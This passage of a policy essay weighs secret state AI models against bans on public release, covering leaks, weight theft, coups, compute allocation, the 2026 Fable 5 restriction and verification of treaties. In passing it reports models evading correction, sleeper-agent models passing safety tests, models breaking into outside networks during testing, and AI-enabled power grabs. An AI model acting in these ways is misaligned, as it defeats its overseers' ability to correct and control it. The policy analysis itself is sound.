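The rest of the country can still use permitted models, so the state loses only the extra benefit that wide use of the better, hidden model would have brought. Ding's theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that a hidden model would transform a country's economic position, but little reason not to build one.

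### Leaks and theft

Every person who knows about the model can expose it. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a newspaper or a foreign government. The table shows how likely the model is to stay secret if people act independently.

| People who know | Secret survives one year | Secret survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% | less than 1% |

The real rate could be much lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but 17 years passed between the treaty that banned it and Pasechnik's defection. That is roughly one defection in several hundred thousand person-years. At a rate of one per 300,000 person-years, a secret known to 1,000 people would have about a 98% chance of lasting five years. But Soviet scientists could hardly travel abroad and had no treaty inspectors to report to. People who can easily emigrate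 and find well-paid work elsewhere would probably be harder to keep quiet.

A hidden model could reduce the number of people who need to know about the project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI workers can't leave the building, that their owner can record everything they write and erase their memories, and that a small group of scientists could direct thousands of them. The same systems could watch the remaining staff for signs of disloyalty. This would help the project stay secret for longer, but it would still need a few people, and they would know a great deal.

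A leaker also needs evidence. The post suggests that the public might dismiss an employee's warning as the usual AI hype, and one commenter proposed that a company could arrange false leaks until people stopped listening. Logs of the model at work or a large set of internal documents would be harder to dismiss. A rival government would take even a vague warning more seriously than the public would, because it has a strong reason to check the warning and its own intelligence to compare it with.

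Theft of the model's weights would do more damage than a leak. The thief would get the model as well as evidence that it exists, and could run tests to show other countries what it can do. This would make it easier to prove a violation to sceptical allies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* notes that a thief could also distil the model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, as DeepSeek has done with its own R1. The article cites two earlier security failures at AI companies. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how it designs its AI, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

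A government can guard a secret site better than a company can guard its offices. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, as Kokotajlo points out. Ultra, the intelligence produced by Britain's codebreaking centre, also leaked, through John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked there. Both secrets were kept from the wartime enemy but leaked to an ally that later became the main rival.

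A rival that stole the model might also keep the theft secret. If it ran the model or used it to find and fix flaws in its own software, the violating state would still believe it was ahead. That state might then take risks in a crisis that made sense only if it still had the lead.

### Fewer people to check the model

Secrecy makes it harder to discover that a model doesn't do what its owner wants. Kokotajlo's main argument against secret development is that only a few dozen people would decide whether the model was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of leaders would judge their warnings while under pressure to continue. He proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models that companies use internally. He estimates that this kind of openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking whether a model is safe. A state couldn't give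 that many outsiders access and keep its model secret.

Users will eventually notice if a model gives poor answers. Kokotajlo is most concerned about a model that tries to stop people from finding and correcting its faults, because a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once the model is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to their systems. Rivals might also introduce faults deliberately. The Cipher Brief describes experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved later, and warns that China could use similar methods against American systems. A saboteur who got into a covert project could do the same, with fewer people to notice.

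In 2026, AI models that companies were testing reached outside systems without permission, and people found out. If a state's secret model did the same, it could damage a foreign network and expose the model's existence. The state would have to explain the accident without revealing its cause.

A state that keeps its model secret can test it without commercial deadlines, keep it off the internet, and deny it to criminals who would look for ways to misuse it. These advantages matter most if the state uses the secrecy to be careful. But a government that broke an agreement to get ahead before anyone noticed would have a strong reason to hurry.

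### Power for the few who have access

A hidden model can also threaten the government that owns it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Plotters have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If AI can do enough of the work of soldiers and officials, plotters need fewer willing people. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to particular leaders, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

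A hidden model creates the third danger by design. The people in charge of it could use it to plan a takeover, find compromising information about judges and generals, or break into the networks of their own armed forces. Other parts of the government would have no comparable model to defend themselves, and might not know they needed one. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to powerful systems so that each can check the others, but every group added to a covert project is another possible source of leaks.

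Telling the head of government about a secret project doesn't solve the problem of oversight. Kokotajlo argues that the project's leaders would have good reason to tell the president even if their intentions were bad. A president who had approved the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor. The legislature and the courts would still know nothing, and the president would now share the leaders' exclusive access to the model.

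Whether this is a drawback depends on who makes the decision. A democracy could lose the institutions the model was supposed to protect. A dictator might welcome a tool that made him less dependent on officials and soldiers, but he would have to trust whoever ran it. Dictators often divide their security services so that no chief becomes strong enough to overthrow them. A chief who controlled the only copy of the model might be more dangerous to the dictator than a foreign rival.

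## What a ban on public release still achieves

Codebreaking, sabotage and weapons design all take place inside government buildings, so a rule about who else may use a model seems to miss most of what makes a hidden model valuable. The case against release bans runs as follows:

1. A state's main strategic gains from a frontier model come from using it.
2. A state can use a model without releasing it.
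3. A release ban neither limits internal use nor reveals it.
4. So a release ban leaves the state's main gains untouched.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) comes closest to this argument, although it criticises companies for relying on safety tests just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while its developer only stores it or uses it privately. Thieves can take the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. A release ban takes effect at the same late stage, so it does nothing about these dangers either.

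During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) presents this as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear before release. Unlike OpenAI, a state would break into networks deliberately, but it wouldn't need public users to do so either.

The second premise is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI's unreleased model produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The first is mostly true, but a state gets some benefits only by releasing a model. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Such adoption could give China influence that a secret model cannot provide.

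Release can also hurt a rival's companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) describe how Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a single day after DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. They think China releases such models partly to damage the American industry. A release ban would take this option away from China, at least for models above the limit.

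The third premise is true of the ban's direct effects. But the ban could also indirectly change how many chips companies devote to research and how much outsiders know about that research, and either change could make internal use more valuable.

The conclusion may understate the problem. A release ban would also keep the best models from banks, power companies and software makers, and a strict ban would have forbidden Project Glasswing. More of the flaws that a hidden model finds would therefore stay unfixed.

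### Criminals, copied weights and profits

A release ban is most useful against people who could never build a frontier model themselves. METR accepts that safety tests before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. A ban would prevent the same harms more completely, because the model would have no customers.

A ban on public release affects states that depend on other people's models, though it does little to restrain a state that has its own hidden model. A Chinese group used Claude against about thirty targets in late 2025 and got into roughly four of them, according to Dodge and Hochberg. If Anthropic had kept Claude to itself, the group would have needed a different model.

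The most lasting benefit of a ban is that it stops developers from publishing weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Published weights also help governments that are behind. Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei all built DeepSeek's R1 into their products within days or weeks of its release, and an intelligence agency could have started using it just as quickly in secret. A ban therefore slows down a state with a weak AI programme but has almost no effect on a state with a better model, which wouldn't have published its own weights anyway.

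A ban also reduces the profit from building the most capable models. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A company that couldn't sell a new model would find it harder to persuade investors to pay for training it. A covert state project doesn't depend on sales, so the lost sales would affect it only if the state relies on those companies for models, engineers or chips.

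### What happens to the customers' chips

If companies can't serve customers with their best models, they might use the spare chips to develop better ones. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that puts 50% of its compute into research on more capable models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets. If the company moved all its customers' chips into capability research, the share would rise from 50% to 95% and the pace would rise by a factor of

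√(95/50) = √1.9 ≈ 1.4

This case extends Gan's model beyond its intended range, because research never exceeds 50% there. By the same equations, Gan's climb to the top level of capability would take 14.6 months instead of 18. The time falls by less than the factor of 1.4 because the company keeps adding chips, and a faster climb ends before the later ones arrive.

The 45% share is an assumption, and companies differ. Tom's Hardware calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on research and development in 2025. The pace might also grow faster or slower than the square root of compute. The table shows the increase in pace for different exponents, where 0.5 is the square root. Safety research stays at 5% throughout.

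| Customers' share before the ban | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (research rises from 50% to 95%) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 27% (research rises from 68% to 95%) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

These are upper bounds, since the company could still sell models below the agreed limit. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply. Many of them would probably accept a permitted model, and the company would keep using its chips to serve them.

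The boost would also fade if the company could no longer afford new chips. Suppose its stock of chips would have doubled every six months without the ban, as in Gan's model, but stops growing when the ban begins. After about five and a half months, the company has only as many chips for research as it would have had without the ban, and from then on it has fewer.

In practice, the effect of lost revenue might come later, because AI companies order chips long before they use them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12–18 months ahead. If those deliveries continued after a ban, they could cover most or all of a 14.6-month climb. But someone would have to pay for them, and Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once fully delivered. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that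 the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its committed spending.

A government could step in as the buyer, though $103 billion is about what the United States requested for all its intelligence programmes in 2025. The company would then have one customer, and a ban meant to restrain frontier AI would have turned a commercial developer into a supplier of models for internal use. A ban does not directly free up chips for a covert project, which has no customers whose chips it could reassign.

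An agreement could address this by regulating how companies divide their compute. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares for customers and for safety research, which would keep many chips serving the public. Alternatively, the agreement could require companies to move the customers' chips to safety research. In Gan's scenario, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% by reducing the customers' share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so these figures only roughly indicate how much the reallocation of chips could matter.

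Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, and its estimate that 6% of research compute goes to safety depends on labels that staff applied to one week's work. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company could follow the rule and still speed up.

### What outsiders stop learning

When a company releases a model, users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors start finding out what it can do. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that when a model is used only internally, outsiders learn just what the company tells them. METR is concerned that people can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. For example, people who know that AI can produce photorealistic images will be more suspicious of a shocking photograph.

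Foreign governments would also lose information. A country's public models show the minimum that its developers can do. Under a release ban, those models could not exceed the permitted limit, so a state with a far better hidden model would look the same as a state without one. A leading laboratory that released nothing new for a year would normally attract questions, but under a ban it would appear to be complying.

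Some news of a secret model would still get out. Forrest (2026) recalls in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that Fortune revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos models in late March 2026, before the company had said anything publicly. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only days later, and a state determined to keep its model secret would guard it much more closely.

A better-designed ban could require developers to report dangerous capabilities without releasing the model. METR recommends testing for these capabilities before staff use a model widely, and telling the public about the dangers without disclosing everything about the model. It accepts that secrecy gives some protection against thieves, who can't target a model they haven't heard of. Reports would restore some of the information about companies that outsiders lose under a ban, but a state that wanted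 to hide its model could choose not to file one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two frontier models that Anthropic had released on 9 June as successors to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was for the general public and automatically passed dangerous requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to some Glasswing partners and, according to Forrest, to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries.

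On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". RUSI, which quotes the letter, says the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited national security, and the government and the company also disagreed about an apparent jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't easily tell which customers were foreign, so it cut off all its customers.

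The order restricted use of the models but not possession of them. Anthropic's American employees and American government agencies could lawfully keep using both models, though neither RUSI nor Forrest names an agency that did. Lutnick could therefore take a model away from the whole public while leaving it available to his own government.

The order went further than a release ban in one way, by partly banning internal use. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the government applied this rule to Anthropic's staff. Such a ban might harm a company that employs many foreign researchers more than losing some customers would.

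Both models were still unavailable when Forrest wrote on 30 June, though the dispute had begun to ease. RUSI reports that after a meeting at the G7 summit, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and that the White House and the company were working on a way to assess how serious a model's flaws are. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic was selling an updated version, Fable 5.1, by September. So the public had access to this line of models again within about three months, but that doesn't establish when the government lifted the order or what it got in return.

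The episode suggests that a government can enforce a release ban on its own companies quickly. Anthropic could comply at once because it kept the weights on machines it controlled. Forrest warns that an order issued after release may not work for an open model.

It also shows who loses from such a ban. Three days after Mythos 5 came out, organisations in 15 countries lost a tool for finding flaws in their software. A foreign intelligence service with a hidden model would have kept it and faced weaker defences. Allied governments learned that Washington could cut them off overnight, and RUSI thinks this strengthened the case for building their own models. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If more countries respond by building their own models, there will be more national programmes in which someone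 could hide one.

The United States acted alone, giving up public access to two models while China gave up nothing, so the case provides no evidence about whether rivals would comply with a shared ban.

### Laws that cover internal use

Some laws already apply before release. Kwon and Casper studied the main American and European rules for frontier AI as of January 2026 and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. It is often unclear whether a rule covers a particular internal system. The rules also tend to require checks at fixed times, although a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time. And regulators have no independent way to find out which internal models exist. The table summarises the findings.

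| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | What regulators learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, if a developer puts a system into service for its own use; systems solely for scientific research are exempt | The developer's safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it doesn't define "extensively", a term that decides when the duties apply | Quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days, and information from protected whistleblowers |
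| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term, and only within New York | Quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a US federal bill) | Regulators can enforce it only after external release | Code, data and weights, if they already know which company to ask |

For comparison, Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. None of the AI rules gives regulators similar access.

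All of these rules are aimed at developers and would do little about an intelligence agency's own model. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Act would apply if an agency also used its system for ordinary policing, but a model that only analysed intercepted messages would remain exempt. A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, quoted by Forrest, made it official policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications".

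Governments leave their own spies and soldiers out of laws meant for companies, so better domestic laws won't stop a hidden model, however carefully they define "deployment". Only an agreement between states could do that, and it would have to let each side check what the other's government was doing.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has drafted one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits training, AI chips and research. The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 took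 about 4×10^24 operations, so developers have already exceeded the limit.

A state with 100,000 hidden H100s, running at 40% of their nominal speed, could cross this limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. The proposal therefore depends on finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, while the coalition tracked new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. At that speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

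Scher and colleagues also want to restrict AI research, because better algorithms would gradually make the limits useless. At the threefold yearly improvement they cite, a result that now takes 10^24 operations would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and a state could train the model without approval. They think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. The coalition would interview them, gather intelligence on their work and protect whistleblowers.

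The proposal addresses existing models less fully, and lets people go on running them because it is meant to preserve current uses of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained a model that is dangerous to run, an agreement would have to control running models as well as training them, and that this would require more invasive measures.

A state that finished its hidden model before signing might not need a large secret data centre. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold the trillion-weight model from the earlier example and run 20 copies of it at 25 tokens per second with long contexts. A thousand such groups would provide 20,000 copies without any group exceeding the limit. The state would still have to account for 16,000 chips, so the agreement would depend on how well the coalition had traced them.

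Inspectors with access to the chips can probably tell whether they are training a model or running one. Finding out what the model is used for is much harder. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. To catch this, inspectors would have to read the requests, and no government will let a rival read its intelligence service's requests. Gan mentions work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state.

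A rule about which models a state may run would be easier to check than a rule about how it may use them. In principle, inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with a list of permitted models, without learning what the state asks the model to do. This would work only on chips the inspectors could access.

### The objection that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, reject any such agreement. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts and agencies, they say, would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would let Chinese ones ignore them. They also say that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in models and chips. They consider verification almost impossible and recommend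 that the United States deny China advanced chips and develop AI as fast as it can.

The objection is weak against a release ban. A state that breaks the ban has to give its model to outsiders, who will probably notice. It could secretly supply a few trusted customers, but it couldn't publish the weights or sell to the general public without being detected. Unfortunately, compliance is easy to check only because the ban doesn't cover secret uses. Dodge and Hochberg could reasonably reply that China would be happy to obey a rule that restricted it so little.

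Their argument is much stronger against limits on training or internal use. The best reply is that an agreement can work without trust if each side expects cheating to leave it worse off. In Gan's model of a pause, a 32% chance of being caught in time was enough to deter cheating, so critics who demand near-certain detection are asking for more than deterrence requires.

But the same model supports some of Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed costs, the most monitoring that both would pay for gives a 49% chance of catching a violation within the 12 months the weaker country needs to catch up. A government that insisted on a 90% chance would get no agreement. As both sides add chips, the time available for catching a violation shrinks, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months of a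 36-month pause. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would never sign if it cost twice as much. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that the cost of verification can matter more than the honesty of the parties.

The historical evidence that Dodge and Hochberg cite also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it. Better inspections wouldn't have solved that problem. The case illustrates Iklé's worry about what happens after detection and suggests that the parties should agree on a response before anyone cheats.

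The United States would also have a motive to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg may be right that American companies would obey the law, but an American agency could have a hidden model. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so China would demand inspections too.

Export controls, which Dodge and Hochberg prefer, have some of the same weaknesses. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where chips go after they leave the factory. Dodge and Hochberg admit that nobody enforces the current controls rigorously enough. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. A treaty would be harder to enforce in one respect, since inspectors would have to look for chips inside China,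 including any that China made itself. But export controls give the United States no right to look there, and without an agreement China could train and use the same model without breaking any promise.
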